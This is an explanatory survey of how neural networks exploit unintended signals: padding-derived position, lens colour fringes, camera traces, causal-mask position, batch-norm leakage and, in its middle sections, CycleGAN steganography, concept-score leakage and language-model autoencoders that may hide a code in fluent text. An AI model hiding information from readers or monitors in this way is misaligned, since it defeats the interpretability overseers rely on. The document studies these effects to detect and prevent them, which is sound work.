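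strength = average size of the difference ÷ standard deviation of the padded values

By this measure, the pattern in VGG-19 became about eighteen times stronger during training, going from 0.07 to 1.23. In ResNet-50 it rose from 0.09 to 0.82. Most of the growth came in the first ten passes through the training data, and it continued more slowly after that. Training amplified a weak signal that was already there, as it did with the faint grid traces in StyleGAN2.

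Lin and colleagues also tried to deprive the network of a signal by filling the border with random values that matched the nearby pixels. The trained VGG-19 still scored 1.24, about the same as with zeros, reflected pixels or copied pixels. They conclude that the pattern depends much more on training than on the kind of padding, and that networks form it because it helps them learn.

The high score for random padding doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that the border still affects the trained network's internal values, but not that the network can work out position from them. The formula averages the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so a disturbance that changes from picture to picture raises the score just as a steady one does. Only a steady disturbance is much use for working out position.

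Lin and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticize an earlier test by Kayhan and van Gemert. In that test, a network has to report whether a red square is to the left or right of a green one. In training, one answer always goes with squares in the upper half of the picture and the other with squares in the lower half, and the test pictures reverse this. The pictures had a black background, which a network receives as zeros, so the zero padding blended into it. A network with an extra-wide border of zeros scored 89% on the reversed pictures and so seemed to ignore location. On a grey background, the same design scored 5%.

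Networks without padding also did badly on the reversed pictures, scoring 3% on black and 30% on grey. Their filters together covered the whole picture, and Lin and colleagues think this was enough to work out coordinates. Even without padding, a network can still get information about position from the edge of the grid.

### Filters that respond to padding

*Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) looked for the individual filters that detect padding. The researchers compared each filter's outputs along the border with its outputs in the middle of the picture. Ordinary edge detectors also react to a border of zeros, so the researchers then compared the border outputs with only the most extreme outputs from the middle, and counted a filter as padding aware if its border outputs still stood out.

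About 2% of the filters the researchers examined passed: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. That share depends on the threshold they chose, and a slightly looser one more than doubled the count for ResNet-50. When they replaced zero padding with reflection padding, the border outputs of the filters they examined closely became indistinguishable from the rest.

One filter in ResNet-50 shows how a later layer can spread the effect of padding inward from the edge. It responded strongly along the second row from the top, where a filter three pixels high doesn't touch the padding. The response disappeared when the researchers switched to reflection padding, so the filter must have been getting the location of the edge from an earlier layer.

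To measure how these filters affect classification, the researchers changed the padding for only the 81 filters in ResNet-50. The average probability the network gave "cheetah" rose by about 10%, and "drum" fell by about 9%. Most of the classes that gained were animals, and none of the 25 classes that lost more than about 7% was a single kind of animal. The network had apparently been using the border as weak evidence against animals, possibly because photographers frame them more carefully. Changing the padding for the same number of randomly chosen filters affected far fewer classes.

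However, of the 5,000 pictures (a tenth of the test set) whose outputs shifted most, only 67 received a different label. The filters are common, but they don't seem to matter much for this task.

### Does the border help or harm?

Removing padding can hurt a network mainly by lowering its resolution, rather than by depriving it of position information. Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG16 to label every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to, and its score fell from 23.1% to 12.3% without padding. This suggested that networks rely heavily on the position information they get from padding. But removing the padding also shrinks the grid at every layer, which blurs the final labelling. Islam and colleagues later separated the two effects using a smaller network, which scored 64.1% with padding and 9.2% without it. When they enlarged the unpadded network's shrunken grids to the normal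 size, it scored 61.9%, so nearly all of the loss in that experiment came from the lower resolution.

Reflection padding is a fairer comparison, because it keeps the resolution and reveals little about position. On street scenes, where the road is always at the bottom, zero padding scored 74.0% and reflection padding 73.9%. The gap was slightly wider in the outermost 5% of the picture, where zero padding scored 72.6% and reflection padding 71.9%. Reflection padding did better on textures, where position is irrelevant. On one collection, ResNet-50 scored 85.0% with reflection padding and 81.7% with zero padding.

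Islam and colleagues pasted small pictures at random places on a large white background and asked networks for the object's class, which doesn't depend on its location. With the largest background, a padded network was right 79.7% of the time and an unpadded one 24.9%. On a black background, the unpadded network reached 78.8%. They interpret this as evidence that position helps a network learn to recognise objects. But the black background also put zeros directly around each picture, and they note that any other colour produces stray responses there, so the benefit may have come from a cleaner outline rather than from position.

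Islam and colleagues cite work by Alsallakh and colleagues, who found that padding can leave blind spots where a network misses small objects. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out that a single row of zeros anywhere inside a picture would activate the filters that detect padding. They suggest inserting such rows at random during training and recommend reflection padding by default, unless every picture has the same framing, as in retinal scans or footage from a fixed camera. The measured differences support this advice, though the choice will barely matter for many tasks.

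### Locating a patch by its colour fringes

The next network worked out position from the photographs themselves. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) aimed to teach a network about objects without human labels. It showed the network two neighbouring square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which direction, out of eight, led from the first to the second. Someone who recognises a cat's ear and nose can answer easily, and the network was meant to recognise objects and their parts in the same way.

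The researchers had expected the network to take shortcuts. A line or texture that runs from one patch into the next reveals the patches' relative position, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. Long lines can cross a gap, so they also moved each patch at random by up to seven pixels in each direction.

Some patches still contained clues to their position. When the researchers searched for patches that the network treated as similar, some of the matches showed unrelated things but came from the same place in their photographs and had similar colour fringes.

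A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration. In some cameras the green part of the image is slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. If the lens shrinks green by a fraction *ε*, a detail at position **r**, measured from the centre of the picture, has its green part out of place by:

**d** = −*ε***r**

The displacement points towards the centre and grows with distance from it. If *ε* is 0.1%, a detail 300 pixels to the right of the centre has its green part shifted about a third of a pixel too far left, leaving a thin green fringe on one side and a magenta one on the other. The displacements of two patches differ by −*ε*(**r**<sub>2</sub> − **r**<sub>1</sub>), and the direction of **r**<sub>2</sub> − **r**<sub>1</sub> is the answer to the task. The network can find this direction without measuring how strong the lens's fault is.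 The gap and the random shifts don't prevent this, because each patch contains its own fringes.

To confirm the explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. It wasn't very accurate overall, but on the tenth of photographs where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed colour along the green–magenta axis, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. Selecting the best tenth makes the network look more accurate than it is, but this applies both with and without the colour removed, so the rise is good evidence that the network was using the fringes to locate patches.

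The fix is a small calculation on every pixel. With *a* = (−1, 2, −1) as the green–magenta direction in red, green and blue:

new colour = colour − ((2 × green − red − blue) / 6) × *a*

Pure green (0, 255, 0) becomes dark grey (85, 85, 85), and pure magenta (255, 0, 255) becomes light grey (170, 170, 170). The fringe loses its colour but keeps a difference in brightness. That difference may be one reason the error didn't return all the way to 0.371, and ordinary clues such as sky at the top of the image could be another.

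The alternative, cruder fix kept one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replaced the other two with faint noise, so the network had no other colour to compare it with. Networks pretrained with either fix then learned object detection better than a network of the same design that started from scratch, scoring 45.7% and 46.3% against 39.8%. A network pretrained on human labels reached 54.2%.

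Lens fringes are in the data, like the grass behind cows in photographs, but they come from a flaw in the camera lens. A designer can remove much of the fringing in one place without collecting new pictures.

Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, deliberately used the same traces. They divided photographs into sixteen cells and trained a network to tell which cell a small patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, against 6% for guessing, and did best on detailed patches with visible fringes. Accuracy rose considerably when they exaggerated the inward shift of green. It also rose when they darkened the corners, as lenses often do. They used the network to help detect cropped photographs.

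### Camera traces in current image encoders

Modern image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use, still pick up traces of the camera. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, leaving each one unchanged and training a simple linear classifier to recover facts about how a picture had been taken or stored.

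Encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, kept the most information about how a picture had been processed. With the best of them, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time about which of six JPEG compression settings had been used, compared with 17% for guessing. People seldom notice the effects of any of these settings.

Testing whether encoders detect a camera's maker is harder, because people may photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, which left the encoders unable to recognise the objects. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets. Using the remaining border, the classifier picked the right maker out of nine more than 20% of the time for every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% for some, compared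 with 11% for guessing.

The traces also affect how well the encoders match photographs of the same subject. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to search for the matching photograph. For some encoders, the match was nearly always the top result when all the wrong photographs came from a different type of camera than the search photograph. When the wrong photographs came from the same type, every encoder did worse, and the success rate of one that had been nearly perfect fell below 85%. A shared camera therefore made unrelated photographs seem more alike.

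Ramos and colleagues suspected that caption-trained encoders keep these traces because their training rarely alters the pictures. They trained one with random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. This greatly reduced the compression and sharpening traces, but the effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. The explanation is incomplete, since the SigLIP encoders were trained without such heavy alterations and still retain less about compression than other caption-trained models. Nobody has a full list of the traces to remove, whereas Doersch's colour fix dealt with a known fault.

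### Word order from the causal mask

Language models need position for a more basic reason than image networks do. Most of them are transformers, which rely on attention layers. An attention layer computes scores for how relevant each token is, turns them into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

output = weight<sub>1</sub> × value<sub>1</sub> + weight<sub>2</sub> × value<sub>2</sub> + … + weight<sub>*n*</sub> × value<sub>*n*</sub>

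Attention combines information from tokens by summing, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that a transformer with nothing else added can't distinguish a text from any reordering of it, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same to it. Designers therefore add position encodings. Some give each token a number-like label for its place, and others, such as the widely used rotary encodings, adjust attention's relevance scores according to the distance between tokens.

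Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask is meant to stop the model from using the next token while it learns to predict it. But the mask also makes the first token average over one item, the second over two and the hundredth over a hundred.

That is enough to recover position. Suppose the text opens with a special start token, and one attention head (one of the parallel averaging units in a layer) gives equal weight to every token available. Let the start token have the value 1 and all the others 0. At the *n*th token the head's output is:

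(1 + 0 + … + 0) / *n* = 1/*n*

The fourth token gets 0.25 and the hundredth gets 0.01, and later layers can recover the position from these values. The signal becomes harder to read as the text gets longer, because neighbouring positions differ by 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). This difference is about 0.009 at the tenth token and 0.000001 at the thousandth.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models trained without position encodings did almost as well as ordinary ones. Their largest, with 1.3 billion weights, had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model that learned a label for each position. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best encoding they tried, which penalises attention to distant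 tokens, reached 12.51, and its advantage grew with longer texts.

A probe found no position information in the first layer of the model without position encodings. After four layers the probe could estimate a token's position, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with learned encodings. Its estimates were sharper near the beginning of a text than near the end, as expected if the model derives position from 1/*n*. The model also depended on word order, since shuffling the tokens before the one it had to predict raised its average loss from about 4 to about 11.

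Haviv and colleagues conjectured that models work out position from the causal mask, and they tested this on models without one, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Without position encodings, these models had a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 with learned encodings. The two types of model differ in other ways too, but a failure this large is expected, because attention with neither a mask nor encodings sums over words without regard to their order.

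The following year Kazemnejad and colleagues proved the conjecture. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), they showed that the first attention layer can reconstruct positions exactly and that later layers can imitate the usual positional encodings. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) shows that even transformers that keep only a moving window of recent text can in principle carry out any computation without positional encodings.

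Proofs of this kind show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* reports that a model with rotary encodings had a lower loss throughout training on 16 billion tokens than one without positional encodings. The paper's analysis suggests that this is because a model without encodings starts with nearly even attention, and there is a limit to how fast training can make it favour particular positions.

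Designers have nevertheless begun to leave out position encodings on purpose, because rotary encodings tend to fail on texts longer than those in training. Kimi K3, a 2026 language model, has no encodings in the layers that attend to the whole text, and alternates these with layers that favour recent tokens. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026), nobody had properly explained how such models keep track of position.

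Their explanation starts from the same even averaging. In a layer that averages over the whole text, the outputs at the 1,000th token and ten tokens earlier share 99% of their terms, so they are almost identical. In a layer that averages over only the latest 64 tokens, neighbouring outputs share 63 of 64 terms, outputs ten apart share 54, and outputs 64 or more apart share none. If the values are otherwise unrelated, the similarity between two outputs at distance *d*, for a window of *w* tokens, is:

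similarity = 1 − *d*/*w* (or 0 if *d* is larger than *w*)

This signal depends on the distance between tokens, not the length of the text, so it doesn't fade as 1/*n* does. The next whole-text layer can use it to favour recent tokens. It gives only relative position, which fits an earlier finding by Puvvada and colleagues that probes could read a token's absolute position from models with only whole-text layers but not from mixed models.

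Dawes and colleagues found the predicted similarity pattern in models with up to about 350 million weights. It was present before training and grew stronger during it, much like the padding pattern in image classifiers. Most of their models had rotary encodings inside the short windows, which could have produced some of the effect, so they also trained versions with no encodings anywhere. The pattern appeared there too, and narrower windows made it stronger.

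## Networks that hide information in an output meant to be readable

Training can create a side channel, unlike padding and lens fringes, which exist before training starts. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They found that one network had learned to add a faint signal to the street maps it produced, which looked ordinary, and a second network had learned to use that signal.

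### Two generators and a round trip

CycleGAN learns without matched pairs of maps and aerial photographs. It has two generators, *F*, which turns an aerial photograph *x* into a map, and *G*, which turns a map *y* into an aerial photograph. It also has two discriminators like StyleGAN2's, one for maps and one for photographs.

The discriminators alone would accept any realistic map, even one of a different town. The designers therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and what comes back after a round trip through both generators:

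loss = |*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*| + |*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*|

*F* was supposed to show the photograph's content in the map, drawing a road where the photograph has a road, and *G* to work from the roads and buildings drawn there.

### Why the loss demands a hidden record

A map leaves out the colour of the roofs and the position of most trees, so many photographs fit the same map. Suppose 1,000 photographs fit one map. If *F* produces exactly that map for all of them, *G* receives the same input every time and can return only one photograph, which is wrong in at least 999 cases. To bring the loss to zero, *F* has to produce 1,000 different maps, which takes about 10 bits of extra information (2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024).

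The discriminator, meanwhile, pushes all of those maps to look real. Tiny differences between the maps satisfy both requirements. In a map 256 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, each value can encode one bit by being raised one level or left unchanged, so the map can hold 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 bits.

In most of the earlier cases, the network could have done well by the intended mechanism, but training produced an easier one. Here the intended mechanism cannot reach zero loss, because a map with nothing hidden in it doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. Without realising it, the designers had set an objective that rewarded hiding the missing information in the map.

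### The evidence for a hidden signal

One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, yet *G* restored the dots almost perfectly. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every photograph. When they amplified the contrast within small areas of the map, fine-grained patterns appeared in regions that had looked blank.

They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise of about three of the 256 brightness levels did nearly as much damage as far stronger noise. But noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels did little damage, so most of the information must lie in small differences between neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression, which discards much of this fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

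A network can be fragile without using a hidden code, so the next experiment is better evidence. Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field in one copy of a photograph, and a tree in a different place into another copy. They ran both copies through *F* and subtracted the original photograph's map from each result. This gave two faint patterns, *Δ*<sub>1</sub> and *Δ*<sub>2</sub>, one for each tree. They added both to the original map and gave the sum to *G*:

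*G*(*F*(*x*) + *Δ*<sub>1</sub> + *Δ*<sub>2</sub>) = the original photograph with both trees

The result had no unexpected flaws, although *F* had never processed a photograph containing both trees. The signals are apparently weak enough that *G* responds to each one separately and the effects add up. However, adding a tree's pattern to the map of a different photograph did not always produce a tree, so the code isn't a simple dictionary that matches patterns to objects.

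### How the second network cooperates

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network produce an output that someone has chosen. Chu and colleagues showed that *G* is extremely vulnerable to these. For virtually any map, they could find a faint pattern to add that made *G* produce whatever aerial photograph they wanted.

The cycle-consistency loss has almost the same form as that search. It adjusts *F* until its maps make *G* output a particular photograph, so training amounts to a continual attack on *G*. Normally the network under attack is fixed, or its designers train it to resist. Here the loss also adjusts *G*, making it more sensitive to the faint patterns because that lowers the loss. As training went on, smaller alterations were enough to make *G* produce a chosen photograph.

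### An extra channel, or a filter

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, beside red, green and blue, so that the network could store the extra information without hiding it, but they left this for future work. Later researchers mostly tried to destroy the hidden signal.

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, compared several ways to stop CycleGAN from hiding information in the microscope images it generates. They wanted labelled examples for training a program to find cell nuclei, which experts otherwise have to outline by hand. They drew random ellipses as a mask and had CycleGAN turn the mask into a realistic image. In one severe case the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator used it to rebuild the mask of many nuclei almost perfectly.

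A microscope image can show every nucleus in the mask, so the argument about unequal information doesn't explain this case. Utz and colleagues suggest that an image with missing nuclei looks as real as a complete one, so the discriminator has little basis for rejecting it. The hidden copy was an ordinary shortcut, and it ruined the examples because the mask marked nuclei that the image didn't contain.

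Their filter uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. They set the finest half of the waves to zero and converted the rest back into an image. The second generator received this filtered image, while the discriminator still received the original. They also tested two earlier remedies, a denoising network and added random noise.

They then trained a nucleus-finding program on each set of generated images and tested it on real images. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of reported nuclei that are real (precision) with the share of real nuclei found (recall). The stricter test requires a closer match between the reported outline and the true one.

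| Treatment of the generated image | F1, looser test | F1, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Cosine filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Noise-removing network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

On the looser test, the filter raised precision from 74.3% to 94.0%, while recall fell from 63.7% to 61.1%. This would be expected if training on the faulty masks had led the program to report nuclei in empty places. Results with added noise varied widely across three runs. On a second, more uniform collection of images, the hidden signal was weaker and the filter helped less, raising the stricter score from 77.3 to 85.7.

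Even with the filter, the generated images didn't match the original masks exactly, so Utz and colleagues paired each image with the mask rebuilt from it. This is only safe once the hidden signal is gone. Such a filter should suit cases where the visible content could hold all the information needed to satisfy the loss. With photographs and maps, the loss would still require details that the map can't visibly show.

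### Concept scores with something extra in them

A concept bottleneck model has two parts connected by a layer that people can read. The first part scores an image on a list of concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "curved beak". The second part predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those scores alone. A user should be able to see why the model chose a species, and to correct a wrong score and get a better prediction.

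The scores are usually graded, running from 0 to 1, and a graded score has room for more than a yes or no. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of ravens and crows, all with black wings. The first part gives "black wings" a score of 0.71 for every crow and 0.74 for every raven. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept is correct for every bird. The second part can still separate the species perfectly by calculating:

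*z* = 100 × (score − 0.725)

This gives −1.5 for crows and +1.5 for ravens, which the usual conversion turns into an 18% and an 82% probability of a raven. A user would read the explanation as "it has black wings", which is true of both species and so does not distinguish them.

Even in a larger problem, such as telling 200 species apart, the scores for two concepts could encode the answer. Identifying the species takes about 7.6 bits, and a "yes" score written to two decimal places, from 0.51 to 1.00, has 50 possible values, so it can carry about 5.6 bits.

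### Leakage without joint training

When designers train both parts together, the loss has two terms:

loss = *λ* × (error in the concepts) + (error in the label)

The second term rewards the first part for adding label information to the scores, much as the cycle-consistency loss did with *F*. An obvious precaution is to train the first part on the concepts alone and freeze it before training the second part.

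Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this precaution isn't enough. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images, then chose the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every image, so the true concepts contained no information. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, with equal numbers of each. A model trained in two separate stages should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

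This happens because a graded score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so they would tend to get different scores even though neither is a 4. The scores therefore preserve some of the layout of the data, which the second part can use for a task the first part was never trained on.

Even meaningless concepts leak information in this way. In another test with digits, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by randomly dividing the space of possible images in two. With 100 of these concepts, graded scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.39% accuracy. The true yes-or-no values reached 78.27%, well above chance, because 100 crude answers together still contain a good deal of information about where an image lies in that space. Rounding the scores to yes or no therefore reduces the leak but does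 not eliminate it.

Joint training made the leak larger. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each equally likely to be true, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave the model only two of the concepts. Those two agree half the time, which determines the label. When they differ, the label depends on the third, so the best possible accuracy from the two alone is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, and its scores for the two concepts contained information about the third.

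They then added a spare, unlabelled score for the missing concept, similar to the fourth channel on the map. The spare score did not reliably represent that concept, and the other two scores still leaked information, so providing a place for extra information doesn't ensure that training will put it there.

### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the leak by comparing the label information in a predicted concept *ĉ* with that in its true value *c*:

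leakage = (*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)) / *H*(*y*), or 0 if this is negative

*I* is the information two quantities share, and *H*(*y*) is the information needed to specify the label *y*, both in bits. For the ravens and crows, the true concept shares 0 bits with the species, the score shares 1 bit, and specifying the label takes 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with *λ* = 0.1 and the other with *λ* = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the scores with the true concept values, the model with *λ* = 0.1 lost no accuracy. The other fell 67 percentage points short of the accuracy the true concepts allow, because the replacement had erased the signal its second part relied on.

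A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for a design that predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts entirely, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

### What rounding costs

"Hard" models pass only yes-or-no concepts to the second part. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard designs with three graded ones on three collections of images. The hard designs showed almost no leakage by the measure above, but the cost in accuracy ranged from nothing to nearly everything:

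| Collection | Graded concepts | Hard concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70–74% | 72–73% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 80–83% | 52–70% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 71–75% | 9–10% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes and 40 concepts, mostly features, such as body parts, that many classes share. A classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy, so the hard models were doing nearly as well as the concepts allow. The graded models also predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy. About 60 points of their classification accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the named concepts.

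Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give a less reassuring explanation for why rounding appears not to reduce accuracy in the bird results. Researchers usually train on labels that are identical for every image of a species. If most images of a species show a red wing, every image is labelled "red wing", including those where the wing is out of sight. A model can then recognise the species by any means and fill in the standard list of concepts. Since each species has its own list, the rounded yes-or-no answers still identify it.

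With species-wide concept labels, rounding a model's scores barely reduced how accurately a simple classifier could identify the species from them (69.0% before, 68.5% after). With labels made for each image separately, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.1%. But a classifier given the true per-image concepts reached only 37.5%, so even the rounded scores contained more information about the species than the concepts they were named after. Only one person labelled each image, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. The standard leakage measure largely misses this problem because it counts only information beyond what the concept labels contain, and the species-wide labels already identify the species.

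Restricting what each score could depend on worked better than rounding. When Saralajew and colleagues computed every score from a patch 33 pixels wide instead of the whole image, the species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Training the two parts jointly raised recoverable species accuracy to 55%, while concept accuracy dropped from 90% to 71%. Models trained on species-wide labels also often used the wrong patches, judging the body, wings and tail from the head.

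### Should every leak be closed?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model on the bird images with 22 concept scores and 500 additional, unlabelled values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

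Models with so many unlabelled values usually ignore a user's corrections. His model responded to them because its loss had an extra term, which penalises errors in the label when the concept scores are replaced with their true values during training. The replacement erases any extra information hidden in the scores, which encourages the model to store that information in the 500 unlabelled values instead. This may be why his unlabelled values worked when the single one in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues did not.

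Whether this is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, and a doctor can't check a recommendation based on a hidden estimate of that. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage would be much less accurate. That is a fair reply for identifying birds, but for cancer treatment it seems better to add the missing concept to the list, where the doctor can see it.

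### The same arrangement with written text

Language models have produced unreadable text under a similar loss, without anyone prompting them to. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted to translate activations, the lists of numbers inside a language model as it processes text, into English. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction:

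loss = average of |activation − rebuilt activation|<sup>2</sup>

As with CycleGAN, this formula does not require the message in the middle to make sense. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, so that both started with readable English. They also penalized the writing model for drifting from that style. With these changes, the descriptions stayed readable and the reconstructions came to account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The team has not seen a hidden code in these later runs but thinks one would probably emerge with enough training pressure.

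The early failure was easy to spot because the text was garbled. A penalty that keeps the text fluent acts partly like CycleGAN's discriminator, and could in principle lead the network to hide a code in fluent text instead of preventing the code. Rewording a description without changing its meaning would be a reasonable test for such a code, much as JPEG compression was for the maps.

There is some evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words matters. The researchers took the description of a model about to finish a rhyme and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words to match. They then used the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions to try to make the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked about half the time.

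A readable description may still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as a king who appears nowhere in the original passage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of invented details that could be checked stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstructions.

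## Networks that read the answer from other examples or later words in the batch

A network can also pick up the answer without any hidden code, because the training program handles many examples at once and sometimes mixes them. An image network can get information from the other pictures in the batch, and a language model can get it from later words in the same text, including the word it is supposed to predict.

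### How batch normalisation mixes examples

Most layers process each example separately. Batch normalisation, which makes many image networks easier to train, is an exception. It takes a value computed for every example in the batch, subtracts the batch's mean *μ*, and divides by the batch's standard deviation:

output = (value − *μ*) / √(*σ*<sup>2</sup> + *ε*)

Here *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

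Suppose a batch has three examples with the values 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the normalized outputs are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an example with the value 9 replaces the third one, the outputs become −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The second example hasn't changed, but its output has gone from 0 to −0.56, so later layers can learn something about the third example from the second one's output.

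After training, the program normally replaces the batch's mean and standard deviation with fixed averages gathered during training. These averages carry no information about the other examples in the current batch, so a network that relied on that information does badly, much as Stable Diffusion did when its starting noise no longer contained a trace of the picture.

In *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, Wu and Johnson (2021) show the effect by training a standard classifier on artificial batches of 32 pictures, with exactly two from each of 16 classes. If only one picture in such a batch is clearly a cat, an unclear picture is more likely to be the second cat. The network predicted well on test batches built the same way, but did much worse on randomly drawn batches or with the fixed averages. Normalising over groups of 16 pictures, all from different classes, removes the pattern.

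The same thing happens by accident in Mask R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs. Its second stage examines many candidate regions, and if each graphics processor (GPU) handles one photograph, all the regions in a batch come from the same scene. With batch normalisation in that stage, the detector scored 30.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. When Wu and Johnson shuffled the regions among the GPUs before normalising them, the score rose to 41.7. It was also 41.7 when they computed one mean and standard deviation across all the GPUs, and 41.1 when they left out normalisation in that stage.

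### Matching two views of one picture

Batch normalisation causes more trouble in contrastive learning, which trains a network on images without human labels. Like the patch-prediction task, which networks could solve using lens fringes, it sets the network an artificial problem in the hope that solving it requires recognising objects. The program makes two views of one picture by cropping it and altering its colours at random. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, and training rewards it for producing similar lists for the two views and different lists for other pictures.

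He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, call the first view's list the query, *q*, and the second view's list its key, *k*<sub>+</sub>. Their method, MoCo, has to pick the matching key out of a long list:

loss = −log( exp(*q*·*k*<sub>+</sub> / *τ*) / sum over all keys of exp(*q*·*k*<sub>*i*</sub> / *τ*) )

The product *q*·*k* is large when the two lists are similar, and *τ*, set to 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the query resembles its own key much more than any other. In the full-size version, the 65,536 wrong keys come from earlier batches, saved by the program.

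With ordinary batch normalisation, the network solved this problem easily but learned poor features. According to He and colleagues, it appeared to "cheat", "possibly" because the normalisation let information pass between the examples.

The network could plausibly have identified the matching key from normalisation statistics, because each batch of 256 pictures was split across eight GPUs and each GPU normalised its own 32. Without any precaution, a picture's query and its matching key would both be computed alongside the same 31 other pictures, so similar means and standard deviations would have shaped both. The wrong keys came from earlier batches, where they were computed alongside different pictures. Picking one key out of 65,537 takes about 16 bits of information, and a trace of the shared statistics could supply all of it without the network recognising anything in the picture.

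To fix this, they shuffled the pictures among the GPUs before computing the keys, then put the keys back in order. They did not shuffle the queries. Each query was therefore processed alongside different pictures from its key, so the two no longer shared a trace.

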